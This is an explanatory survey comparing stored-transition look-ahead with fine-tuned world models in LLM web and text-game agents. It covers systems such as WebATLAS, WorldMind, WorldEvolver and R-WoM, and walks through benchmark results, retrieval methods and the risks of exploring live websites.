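# Look-ahead from stored experience versus fine-tuned world models in LLM agents

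## How an agent can foresee the result of an action

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software can connect the model to an environment, such as a website, a desktop computer or a text game. The model then repeatedly reads a description of the current situation, writes an action, and reads what the action did. A language model that works this way is an agent. Many agents pick each action directly from what they have just read, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents reactive.

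In look-ahead, an agent predicts the results of several possible actions before taking one. It can base its predictions on stored records of what earlier actions did, without further training any model, or it can use a model fine-tuned on such records. The two methods differ in how much work each new website requires and in how far ahead their predictions stay accurate.

### A purchase, step by step

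*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated online shop in which a whole task takes only a few clicks. One instruction asks for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rain, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars. The agent starts on a search page, where it can only type a query, which brings up a page of results. Clicking a product title opens that product's page. There, clicking a colour or size selects it without leaving the page, and clicking the description opens a page of details. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode.

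Each page the agent reads is an observation, and each query or click is an action. A transition is one recorded step: the observation before the action, the action itself, and the observation after it.

Behind its pages, the shop has a state, which includes everything that affects what happens next. The transition function, T(s, a) = s′, gives the state s′ that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If s is a results page and a is a click on a product title, s′ is that product's page. In WebShop T is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result; even the search engine returns the same list for the same query. Other environments involve chance, so Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the function more generally, as a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each state that could follow.

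Foresight matters most at the last click, which buys the product and cannot be undone. Yao and colleagues score a purchase by multiplying a factor for the right type of product by the share of the customer's requirements that the product meets. The sneaker instruction contains four requirements (waterproof, soft sole, the colour, the price), so a sneaker that fails only on waterproofing earns three quarters of a point, and only a full point counts as success. In a real shop, the same mistake would leave the customer with an order that is hard to cancel, one of the hazards that Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) considered when designing the web agent in *WebATLAS*.

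### What the agent cannot see

An agent reads observations but never sees the state itself, a condition known as partial observability. In WebShop, each product has a hidden list of attributes that determines the score, so the agent has to infer from the description whether, for example, a sneaker is waterproof. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018), which presents a toolkit for generating text games, gives a simpler example. When an agent enters a room with a locked blue chest, what it should do next depends on whether it has already seen or picked up a blue key, but the room's description leaves that out. The game's earlier replies may not be enough either, since "taken" can follow both "take blue key" and "take red apple". An agent therefore works from its history, the full sequence of observations and actions so far.

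Partial observability also limits any forecast. Suppose two houses in a household game match in every line the agent has read, but a closed drawer holds a mug in one and nothing in the other. T is deterministic in both, yet nobody who has read only the text can tell what "open drawer" will reveal. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict what such games do next, and handled this problem by giving the models a full description of the house at the start. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps probabilities instead, so the agent can ask where an object is and get a list of rooms ranked by likelihood. Prediction is easier for a model that starts with the contents of every drawer than for an agent in an unfamiliar house, so accuracy figures from the two situations are not directly comparable.

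### World models

A world model is anything that predicts the next observation from the current one and a proposed action. If the current observation leaves out relevant information, the prediction also needs the history. A world model differs from the agent's policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. On the sneaker's page, for example, the policy picks a colour, and the world model predicts the page that would follow from that choice.

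In their survey, Li and colleagues include among world models language models with a suitable prompt, language models with further training, and ordinary program code that reproduces the rules of a game. Look-ahead works in much the same way with all of them. The agent proposes a few candidate actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule picks the best. The world model can also make further predictions from its own predictions. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon.

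The idea is older than language models. Control engineering and model-based reinforcement learning (a branch of learning by trial and reward in which the learner has a model of its environment) have long used such predictions for planning, as Zhu recounts. The term "world model" became widely used after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a paper with that name in 2018. In 2023 researchers began using language models to simulate the models' own plans. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), a single model proposes a reasoning step and then, under a different prompt, predicts the resulting situation. Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries many sequences and spends more effort on the promising ones, uses these predictions to choose a sequence of steps. On a block-stacking puzzle, a 33-billion-parameter model using this method beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's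 strongest model, which reasoned step by step without search. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023), which places the method in a wider framework, stresses that the model simulates the entire chain of reasoning without interacting with an outside environment.

That works for a maths problem because everything the next line depends on is already written down. But a website's next page depends on a database that no prompt contains, so the agent needs another source of knowledge about that particular site.

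### Where the knowledge sits, and when the agent uses it

An agent can foresee the result of an action by using knowledge stored in a general model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training has set. A frozen model, whose weights do not change while people use or adapt it, has been trained on enough text about shopping to guess what an "Add to Cart" button does. WebDreamer, a web agent that Li and colleagues cover in their survey, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the page that a candidate click would produce. However, a frozen model cannot supply information about a site that it never learned.

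A transition store keeps knowledge about the results of actions in a searchable record outside the model's weights. The record holds transitions, or rules and summaries drawn from them. WebATLAS, an agent built by Cheng and colleagues, looks up what a click did when its explorers visited the site earlier. Fine-tuning instead puts this knowledge into the weights by training a model further on recorded transitions. The web agent WMA uses a model fine-tuned this way to predict how a page will change.

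An agent can use this knowledge at run time or during training. Look-ahead uses it to forecast results before each action, which takes extra computation at every step. The alternative is to train the agent to choose well without forecasting. In Early Experience, the agent practises predicting next observations, then learns from expert demonstrations, and at run time acts without a forecast. In Simia-RL, the agent practises by reinforcement learning, with a general language model acting as both the environment and the grader. Li and colleagues see an advantage in building the knowledge into the agent, because it then needs no extra model call or simulator at run time. However, such an agent makes no forecast that someone could inspect or reject.

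| Where the knowledge of the environment comes from | Look-ahead before each action | Trained into the agent's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general model | WebDreamer | Simia-RL |
| Transition store | WebATLAS | none |
| Weights fine-tuned on recorded transitions | WMA | Early Experience |

One cell is empty because training an agent on the records in a store copies their content into its weights, as happens in Early Experience. A system can also span more than one row. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) retrieves similar past transitions from a store and passes them to a frozen model, which writes the prediction using both the retrieved transitions and its general weights.

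Many agents with fine-tuned world models also use look-ahead. WMA does, and in their fine-tuning study, Li and colleagues let an agent check single actions against the fine-tuned model before committing to them. Cheng and colleagues distinguish WebATLAS from agents with fine-tuned predictors, such as WMA, but both WebATLAS and WMA choose among candidate actions by predicting their outcomes. They differ in the source of those predictions, so a fair comparison would keep the look-ahead the same and change only the source.

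### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from seven test environments, and they make very different demands on a forecast.

Three of them are websites. WebShop, the source of the sneaker, has 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. For most tasks that change something, programs check the outcome, such as whether an order now exists, so the agent gets credit for any route that works. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VisualAgentBench*, made WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up selection of 165 of these tasks. They fixed implausible conditions and say they removed the tasks that cross several websites. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless report a multi-site score on WebArena-Lite, and give one average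 with those tasks and one without, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which average is used.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a real Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine, with 369 tasks in browsers, spreadsheets, mail and other everyday programs. The agent reads a screenshot, a structured text listing of what is on the screen, or both, and controls the mouse and keyboard.

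The remaining three are text games. TextWorld generates games with deterministic transitions and as many rooms and objects as the researcher wants. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used it in *ALFWorld* to make text versions of six types of household chore, such as heating an object and putting it in its place; 134 test tasks take place in rooms that the training tasks never use. ALFWorld has a small, fixed set of commands, and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its agent ten, including "go to", "take", "open" and "heat". ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, in ten connected locations with 25 kinds of action. A pot on a hot stove keeps warming and a plant without water dies even if the agent does nothing,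 so the next observation depends on more than the last action.

In the fine-tuning study, Li and colleagues class the three text games as structured, because their possible states are bounded and their rules are fixed, and WebShop as open-ended. To predict the result of "open fridge", an agent needs to know what is in the fridge, but to predict a page of search results, it needs to know which of a million products the query will return and in what order.

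### What would count as better

Whether a transition store or a fine-tuned world model serves an agent better is a question that four measurements can answer.

Prediction accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain. The tester gives the world model a real history and the next action, then compares its output with what the environment returned. Exact match is the share of predictions identical to the real observation after normalising the text. It can be too strict because a game may describe one state in several ways, so Li and colleagues treat their TextWorld scores as a lower bound. A close match can also be misleading, because a predicted shop page may agree with the real one almost word for word and still lack the product the agent was looking for. Li and colleagues discuss this failure in their survey.

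Accuracy over several steps needs a separate test. A model that nearly always predicts the next page correctly may still fail in a rollout, because each step starts from a state that may already be wrong (compounding error). One measure is the consistency ratio. The agent carries out tasks entirely inside the world model, then the tester replays its actions in the real environment and divides the replay's success rate by the agent's usual success rate there. If the agent normally completes 50 of 100 tasks and its replayed plans complete 40, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio exceeds 1 when plans made inside the world model succeed more often than the agent's usual ones.

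Users care about task success, so the way to test forecasts is to run the same agent on the same backbone model (the underlying language model) with and without them. Forecasts do not always help. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent picked the right action more often with perfect predictions than with none, but noisy predictions made it do worse than having none.

The effort of adapting is the hardest to measure, and papers can make claims about it without measuring it. It includes the exploration, recorded transitions, training runs and engineering time needed for a new website or a new backbone model. Cheng and colleagues argue that a store makes it easy to switch to either, because their agent needs no training on a particular site. But somebody still has to explore the site first, and a fine-tuned model needs transitions to train on. Both approaches depend on coverage, the share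 of the situations an agent will meet that its records include, and the effort of collecting those records should be counted for both.

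## Collecting and storing transitions

A transition store starts out empty on a new website, so somebody has to visit the site, find out what its buttons and forms do, and decide what to record. Cheng and colleagues describe how WebATLAS, which they built at Amazon, explores a site and records what it finds. In their tests, whether the store helped at all depended on how the system recorded its findings.

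### Exploring without a task

Before WebATLAS attempts any task, several lightweight explorer agents move through the site. They run at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a language model's choices are) and follow different exploration policies so that they do not all click the same links. Their prompts encourage them to cover as much of the site as possible. They get no reward for completing tasks, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to keep information about the test tasks out of the store. Their memory budget is fixed, so they concentrate on the most promising states.

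A language model then turns the recorded visits into two memories. One is a "cognitive map", a graph of transitions. The other holds rules about the site, for example that the date picker accepts only MM/DD/YYYY, or that the admin portal cannot export tables to CSV. If the agent later looks up a click that no explorer tried, the map returns a generic placeholder.

Exploration does not require a language model. *WebNavigator* (2026) presents a program that starts from a site's homepage and clicks through the site level by level, using no model tokens. It compares each new page with the previous one and clicks only the elements that have just appeared. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, use a similar program that follows each branch to a maximum depth. In a long table, it tries the links in one row and skips the other rows because they have the same structure.

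A program that clicks everything may still miss what happens when someone uses the site in an unusual way. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its explorers personas. One might be a first-time visitor to a travel site who searches for a flight without choosing a date. The explorer also sees a running list of the transitions recorded so far and is told to try something new.

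### Raw pages and summaries

The table below shows one entry in raw and summarised form, for a click on "Reports" in a shop's admin panel. The HTML is simplified and invented, and the summary follows an example from Cheng and colleagues.

| | Raw entry | Summarised entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The page's full HTML, including `<li><a href="#">Reports</a></li>` | Admin dashboard |
| Action | `click "Reports"` | Click "Reports" |
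| After | The full HTML again, now including `<li class="open"><a href="#">Reports</a><ul><li>Sales</li><li>Products</li></ul></li>` | A menu opens. New actions: Sales, Products |

Both versions contain the same fact, but to find it in the raw entry, the agent has to compare two long, nearly identical pages. Cheng and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding each kind of map to AgentOccam, an existing web agent, on WebArena-Lite. AgentOccam alone scored 47.9%. A map of raw HTML lowered the score to 44.8%, and a summarised map raised it to 57.4%.

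These averages do not quite match the site-by-site scores that Cheng and colleagues print beside them. Converting those scores into numbers of tasks gives a clearer picture:

| Agent | Published average | Single-site tasks solved (of 155) | Multi-site tasks solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOccam | 47.9% | 74 | 3 |
| With raw map | 44.8% | 73 | 0 |
| With summarised map | 57.4% | 89 | 3 |

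The agent solved 46.7% of the 165 tasks with no store, 44.2% with the raw map and 55.8% with the summarised map. The raw map's loss is only four tasks, three of which span several websites, and a difference that small could be chance. The summarised map's gain of 15 tasks is much harder to explain by chance, so the safest reading is that the summarised map helped and the raw map didn't. Most of the gain came from the shop's admin panel, where the agent solved 25 of 35 tasks, up from 15. On the map website, the agent solved five tasks with either version of the store and eight without one.

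Summaries may help because web pages are long. Li and colleagues note in their survey that a page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), while a typical action changes only a few elements. But length may not fully explain the benefit, because a lookup in the finished WebATLAS returns the raw page along with the summary. The summary may help mainly by telling the agent which part of the page to look at.

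Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, found a similar pattern in a simulated household. Their agent, WorldMind, scored 45.0 without memory on a measure that gives partial credit for finished subgoals. Storing whole successful trajectories and retrieving the two most relevant for each task lowered the score to 36.0. The full system, which stores short lessons instead, reached 58.9. A version that stored short lessons without first checking whether the agent's prediction had really failed scored only 33.9, so short entries help only if they are also correct.

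### Kinds of record

A store can hold more than single transitions. The main alternatives differ in how much of the original experience they keep.

| Record | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transition | Clicking "Reports" opens a menu with Sales and Products | The result of one particular action | The history that led there, and any general lesson |
| Rule induced from a failure | The hand must be empty before picking up an object | A condition that applies in many situations | The details of the case, including possible exceptions |
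| Tutorial or procedure | To heat food, pick it up, go to the microwave, open it, and so on | The order of steps towards a goal | What happens when a step goes wrong |
| State graph | Homepage → Reports → Sales | Which pages exist and how to reach them | How to complete a task on the page |

Single transitions stay closest to what happened, so they are also useful for checking other knowledge. A summary such as "a menu opens" would be too vague for this. In *Enhancing the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues ask a language model to write a transition function as a Python program. They keep every observed transition in a "transition bank" and test the program on all of them. Whenever a prediction differs from what happened, the language model receives the failed case and corrects the code. With GPT-4 writing the code, the method solved every test task in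 a block-stacking puzzle.

WorldMind learns rules from its prediction errors. At each step, the agent writes down an action and the state it expects to follow. After the action, WorldMind uses one prompt to briefly describe the real outcome and another to compare that description with the prediction. By design, only a direct contradiction counts as an error, such as a prediction that the robot holds an apple when its hand is empty. WorldMind then uses a third prompt to find the cause and write a rule. For example, if the agent expected to put an object on a table while standing too far away, the new rule is to walk to the table first.

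WorldMind also writes procedures from successful tasks, and Ren and colleagues tested the rules and procedures separately on 250 household tasks. Rules alone raised the success rate from 41.2% to 46.4% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, but lowered it from 44.4% to 42.4% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Rules and procedures together raised it to 49.2% and 48.0%, respectively. Rules about what not to do may therefore be of little use to an agent that lacks a good plan.

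Procedures can also come from documents that people have already written. R-WoM, a system in the survey by Li and colleagues, retrieves passages from tutorials, so nobody has to explore the software first. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between full procedures and distilled rules. A full procedure is concrete but fails when the new task differs from the old one. A rule covers more cases if the model writing it has interpreted what happened correctly.

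State graphs record how pages connect. In *Go-Browse* (2025), each point in the graph is a web address, and a recorded series of actions links one address to the next. WebNavigator identifies a page by both its address and its structure, so an opened menu counts as a separate state even if the address stays the same. Its agent searches for a kind of page and picks one from the results, and a program follows the shortest recorded path to it. In an analysis of the agent's failures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 12.4% came from choosing the wrong page or finding none. In 58.7%, the agent reached the right page and then made a mistake there, which a graph of pages does little to prevent.

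A stored transition can also record either the whole next page or only what changed. Li and colleagues report that when WebDreamer imagines the result of a click, short descriptions of the change work about as well as full pages for looking a step or so ahead, but become unreliable fastest as the agent looks further. This is probably because the next prediction needs a complete page to start from, which a list of changes does not provide. WebATLAS stores both, which takes more space.

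### How much to explore and what to discard

Exploring a site more deeply raises the success rate, but each added level helps less. On WebArena's discussion forum, *WebNavigator* reports a success rate of 63.2% when the program explored one level deep, 70.8% at two levels, 73.6% at three and 75.5% at four. The right depth also depends on the site. WebNavigator's graph of the map website has only 16 states, while its graphs of the other sites each have more than 100.

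Language-model explorers use more compute. Chen and colleagues run ten exploration episodes of up to 30 steps on each WebArena site, which they say takes about 7 million tokens per site. That is at least 23,000 tokens per recorded step, though all later tasks on the site can use the results. The resulting rules raised GPT-4.1's overall success rate from 30% to 35%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that span several websites, where success rose from 2% to 23%, and from the forum, where it rose from 29% to 42%. On the shop, its admin panel and the code-hosting site, success was three or four percentage points lower with the rules than without them.

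Chen and colleagues suggest that when a site behaves predictably, the rules add little and the longer prompt hinders the agent, which is a good reason to discard predictable entries. Their system passes the full list to a reasoning model, which removes repetitions and trivial facts (for example, that scrolling reveals more of the page) and keeps surprises, such as buttons that do nothing when clicked. On a benchmark in which agents call software functions, this filtering raised the success rate from 61% to 64%.

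Removing near-copies is simpler. WorldMind discards a new entry if its text is at least 95% similar to one already in the store. Even so, a larger store did not always work better. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate was 46.8% with room for 20 entries, 43.2% with room for 30, and 48.0% with room for 50. Ren and colleagues found that at 30 entries, a group of very similar lessons crowded out more general ones because the agent saw only the two best matches. Showing it three brought the success rate back to 46.8%. These rates differ by at most 12 tasks out of 250, so the exact numbers matter less than the crowding effect.

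How much a store adds also depends on the agent. When Hwang and colleagues removed the stored site map from WebChallenger, its score on WebArena-Lite fell from 58.8% to 51.2%, but its score on the forum tasks stayed at 71.4%. Deeper exploration of the same forum had clearly helped WebNavigator, so one agent's results are a poor guide to how much another needs to explore.

### Adding to the store during use

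Some stores stay fixed once exploration ends, as in the system with personas. WebATLAS can continue to learn, because a memory agent decides what to add, change or forget when the system encounters a transition that its map lacks. WorldMind needs no separate exploration phase because it builds its store while it works through its tasks. Writing each new rule takes about 3,100 tokens, and writing each new procedure takes about 1,500.

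Updating during use fills the gaps that matter most, because the agent records the situations it actually encounters. It also makes results depend on task order. When Ren and colleagues shuffled one set of household tasks five times, WorldMind's partial-credit score ranged from 53.3 to 73.3. Updating during use also makes systems harder to compare. WorldMind's later tasks are meant to benefit from earlier ones, whereas Hwang and colleagues reset WebChallenger's memory after each test task to prevent this.

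A store that updates itself can also pick up errors. Ren and colleagues replaced a fifth of WorldMind's entries with rules that looked plausible but were wrong. The partial-credit score fell from 63.0 to 46.7, below the 55.3 of a standard agent with no store. Entries can also become wrong when a site changes.

### The risk of exploring a live site

Cheng and colleagues wanted a store partly so that the agent would avoid actions it cannot undo, such as deleting data. Looking up a recorded result is safe because it changes nothing on the site. But the store contains only the results of actions somebody has taken, so it can show what happens after clicking "Place order" only if an explorer has placed an order.

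This does no harm in WebArena, where the websites are copies that researchers can restore, but on a real shopping site the explorer would have bought something. Encouraging explorers to try new things makes such accidents more likely. Smaller side effects, such as items left in a shopping cart or a changed setting, also alter the pages the explorer records afterwards, and reloading a page does not undo a change that the site has saved.

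WebNavigator's program uses a block list to avoid hazardous operations and links to other websites. The list prevents only the accidents someone anticipated, and it leaves the store without entries for the actions whose results matter most. An explorer without an account or payment details can do less damage, but it cannot see the pages that require them. Where the site's owner can provide a test copy, explorers can try everything. Otherwise, a person can add a written warning to the rule memory, so that no one has to try the action to learn its result.

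Rules induced from failures are a poor substitute for such a warning because the agent learns them only after it has made a mistake. That is acceptable in a simulated kitchen, but not when the mistake deletes a customer's records. Ren and colleagues advise against relying on WorldMind as a safety layer and recommend separate, explicit constraints with outside verification for real-world use.

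## Predicting an outcome from stored evidence

An agent can use a transition store to predict the result of an action in two ways. In direct lookup, it searches for the current page and the proposed action, then reads the page that followed when an explorer took the same step. In conditioned prediction, a frozen model reads several records of similar steps and predicts the result of the new one. Unlike lookup, this method can cover a situation that nobody has recorded, but the model may get it wrong.

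WebATLAS predicts an outcome by looking it up in a map of recorded pages. Cheng and colleagues argue that recorded pages are more trustworthy than pages imagined by a language model, because language models are not trained specifically to predict pages and tend to make things up. This is true only while the record still fits the situation. The map can identify a page by its HTML or its web address. The HTML of an order page changes with every new order, so a search for identical HTML would soon find nothing. The address stays the same, so a search by address would succeed but return an old list of orders.

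### When nothing matches

WebATLAS returns a placeholder for an unexplored click. The placeholder doesn't predict the outcome, but it lets the agent see that the store has no record of that click and treat the result as unknown.

Conditioned prediction hides such gaps. A system that retrieves the five most similar records gets five records even if none is relevant, and the model still writes a forecast. That forecast depends on what the model learned about shops or kitchens in its original training, but it looks the same as one based on good evidence.

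### One forecast, worked by hand

WorldEvolver, which Zhang and colleagues built and tested in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, uses conditioned prediction. It starts with an empty store and adds each transition as the agent works. When the agent drafts an action, WorldEvolver searches the store for similar actions. It splits each action into its distinct words and numbers, then divides the number that two actions share by the number of distinct ones in both together. This ratio is called Jaccard similarity. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), which describes a later system with the same two memories, gives the formula for actions a and a′, where T(a) is the set of words in a:

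s(a, a′) = |T(a) ∩ T(a′)| / |T(a) ∪ T(a′)|

The score ignores the observation entirely. WorldEvolver passes the five transitions with the highest scores to the frozen model.

In one ALFWorld task that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart, and it drafted the action "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". That action has six distinct words. The stored action "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1" has five, because "1" counts only once. The two actions share "take", "soapbottle", "from" and "1", and have seven distinct words between them, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The other scores follow in the same way:

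| Stored action | What happened then | Words shared | Distinct words in both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1 | The agent picked up the bottle | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| go to garbagecan 1 | The agent saw a paper towel roll and soapbottle 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| examine sinkbasin 1 | The agent saw a bar of soap | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
| go to shelf 1 | The agent saw soapbottle 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
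| go to shelf 2 | The agent saw an empty shelf | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |

The last three records share nothing with the draft except a number. They made the top five only because the store had nothing closer.

The model then receives the task, the current observation, the drafted action and the five transitions, with instructions to use the transitions as analogies for what can change and to stay consistent with the current observation. In this case it predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but the game returned "Nothing happens." The agent was probably still holding the first bottle, since an ALFWorld agent can carry only one object. Word overlap cannot distinguish a pickup that works from one that fails, because the text of an action does not include what the agent is holding.

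A confidence filter can withhold the forecast from the agent. If the agent reads the forecast and chooses a different action, WorldEvolver makes a new forecast for that action, which it can then compare with the action's real result.

### Rules from wrong forecasts

WorldEvolver writes rules by comparing its forecasts with real observations. Because a game can describe the same situation in several ways, the language model first breaks both into short facts, such as "apple 1, in, fridge 1". If the facts differ, the model looks for a general rule that would have prevented the mistake. The rules cover only what an action leaves unchanged, for example that examining an object does not move it. They constrain later forecasts by ruling out false changes.

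Each rule starts with an evidence score of 1. Each later observation that supports or contradicts the rule raises or lowers its score by 1/n, where n is the number of rules in memory, and the model is shown only rules with scores above zero. A wrong rule therefore tends to stay in use longer as WorldEvolver collects more rules. With 20 rules in memory, it stays until contradictions outnumber confirmations by 20, and with 100 rules, until they outnumber confirmations by 100.

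The system in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* stores at most 100 transitions and 128 rules, and shows the model no more than eight recent rules for each forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Zhang and colleagues tested one-step forecasts on 195 recorded trajectories from each game. The table shows exact match for Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight Google model:

| World model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
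|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.60% | 0.41% |
| Rules only | 7.53% | 2.71% |
| RAWM, a retrieval baseline | 20.06% | 14.93% |
| Past transitions only | 47.16% | 34.65% |
| WorldEvolver, with both memories | 52.88% | 51.55% |

These figures exaggerate how little the model understands without a memory, because exact match requires the game's own wording. A model that has never seen the game can't know that the game responds to a failed command with "Nothing happens." Token F1, which gives credit for shared words, still roughly doubled in ALFWorld, from 35.5% to 76.8%, but exact match rose almost fifteenfold.

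The memory also supplies information from earlier in the same game. In the prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for the model without memory, the only information about the game is the task, the current observation and the proposed action. That prompt leaves out what the agent found on a shelf ten steps earlier, which WorldEvolver can retrieve. Zhang and colleagues also tested WorldEvolver with both memories emptied before each trajectory, so that it could retrieve evidence only from the current game. Exact match fell only to 43.9% in ALFWorld, but to 20.7% in ScienceWorld. Most of the gain in ALFWorld therefore came from what the agent had seen earlier in the same game, while more than half of the gain in ScienceWorld came from previous games.

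The value of the rules depends on the model. Adding them to the stored transitions raised exact match in ScienceWorld by 16.9 percentage points with Gemma-4-26B. Across the other five combinations of game (ALFWorld or ScienceWorld) and model (Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B or Qwen3.5-9B), the gain ranged from 0.1 to 5.7 points. Gemma-4-31B had the best results overall, with 56.4% in ALFWorld and 62.0% in ScienceWorld. With Gemma-4-26B, the full system increased the average time per forecast from 1.05 to 1.48 seconds.

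### Whether to match the action or the whole situation

RAWM instead converts the observation and action together into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and retrieves the stored transition with the closest embedding. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt this earlier system without its trained scoring component. Their version's library contained all the test trajectories from the start, so it had far more to choose from than WorldEvolver, whose store began empty.

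Nevertheless, when Zhang and colleagues scored only the top-ranked transition in ALFWorld, RAWM was right 52.9% of the time, against 78.3% for matching on the action. They attribute this to the long, repetitive descriptions in these games. The action is short but names the objects that matter, while two steps in the same kitchen share most of their text even if one opens the fridge and the other picks up a mug. The description can therefore outweigh the action.

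The evidence is weaker in ScienceWorld, where the top-ranked transition was right 68.7% of the time with action matching and 65.3% with RAWM. WorldEvolver also gives its model five transitions, while RAWM gives only one. When Zhang and colleagues limited WorldEvolver to one, its exact match in ALFWorld was 40.1%, still twice RAWM's score. In ScienceWorld it was 15.9%, barely above RAWM's 14.9%, even though WorldEvolver still had its rules. Its ScienceWorld score rose to 36.2% with two transitions and 47.6% with three, so the number of examples mattered much more there than the search key.

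*How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the observation can be a useful retrieval key if the system handles it separately from the action. The best method first retrieves the 50 transitions with the most similar observations, then ranks them by action similarity. The alternatives were to join the observation and action into one text, or to add their separate similarity scores. Agents that used the two-stage search earned the most reward in three of four environments. In TextWorld, their total reward was 12.62, against 6.50 with the joined text. In WebShop, the fourth environment, adding the two scores worked best.

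Both studies therefore suggest that a single text joining the observation and the action is a poor search key. It is unclear whether the action alone is enough, because Ashok and colleagues did not test it. The answer probably depends on how much the action reveals about the situation. "Take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1" describes much of it, but a click on "Buy" looks the same on every product page in a shop.

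Even a sensible key often misses the most useful record. Ashok and colleagues took the 20 stored transitions that looked most similar to each test case, gave them to the model one at a time, and checked which led to the most accurate forecast. In TextWorld and in Chameleon, a word game about spotting the player who does not know a secret word, the retriever ranked that transition in its top five at most about 70% of the time. The true figure could be lower, since a better transition may exist outside those 20.

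### Grounding forecasts in tutorials

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes its evidence from software manuals and how-to guides instead of recorded transitions. The paper first tested what language models can predict without these documents, using tasks from WebArena and OSWorld.

In the simplest test, a model saw a web page and an action and had to choose which of two pages came next. The wrong answer was the most similar-looking page from the same trajectory. In a harder test, the model wrote a full plan for a task, and a language model judged whether the plan agreed with a passage from a tutorial that the researchers had chosen by hand.

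| Model | Correct next page, from two options | Correct full plan, no tutorials | Correct full plan, with retrieved tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that the models understand single steps fairly well but lose track over a whole procedure. The two tests are hard to compare directly, though, because guessing gets 50% on a choice between two pages but almost never produces a correct plan. The gain from retrieval is also hard to interpret, because the judge compared the plans with tutorials, and the models with retrieval had tutorials to read. The test shows that a model can follow instructions it has found, but nobody carried out the plans. It also used only 40 tasks, although scores for the plans without retrieval stayed within five points of the originals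 when two other models judged them.

A look-ahead agent also has to judge outcomes, so a third test measured how often the models could pick the more promising of two partial attempts at a task. They chose correctly 84% to 87% of the time.

R-WoM builds on these results in several steps:

1. A language model rewrites the task as a clear search query. "Fork ChatGPT", for example, becomes a question about how to fork the ChatGPT repository in GitLab.
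2. The system retrieves passages with similar embeddings from a collection of more than 30,000. A language model then reorders them by how useful they are for the task, and the system keeps the top five.
3. At each step, the agent proposes several actions. For each one, the world model reads the tutorials and writes a whole rollout in a single response.
4. The world model ranks the rollouts against one another, and the agent takes the action whose rollout ranks highest.

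R-WoM searches once per task, using the goal, whereas WorldEvolver searches again for each action. Retrieval therefore took only about five seconds per task on OSWorld, less than 2% of the total running time. R-WoM also writes each rollout in one response, which takes less computation than WebDreamer's method of calling a model again for every imagined step. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, R-WoM used 76 million input tokens and WebDreamer used 226 million.

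Mei and colleagues then measured task success in both environments. They compared R-WoM with the same agent on its own, an agent that read the tutorials but made no forecasts, and WebDreamer, which made forecasts without tutorials.

| Environment and model | Agent alone | Tutorials only | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
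| OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| WebArena, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |

R-WoM came first in every row. Mei and colleagues report relative improvements of 5.6% to 23.4% over the next-best method, which equal 1.8 to 7.3 percentage points. The gain on WebArena with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about two tasks.

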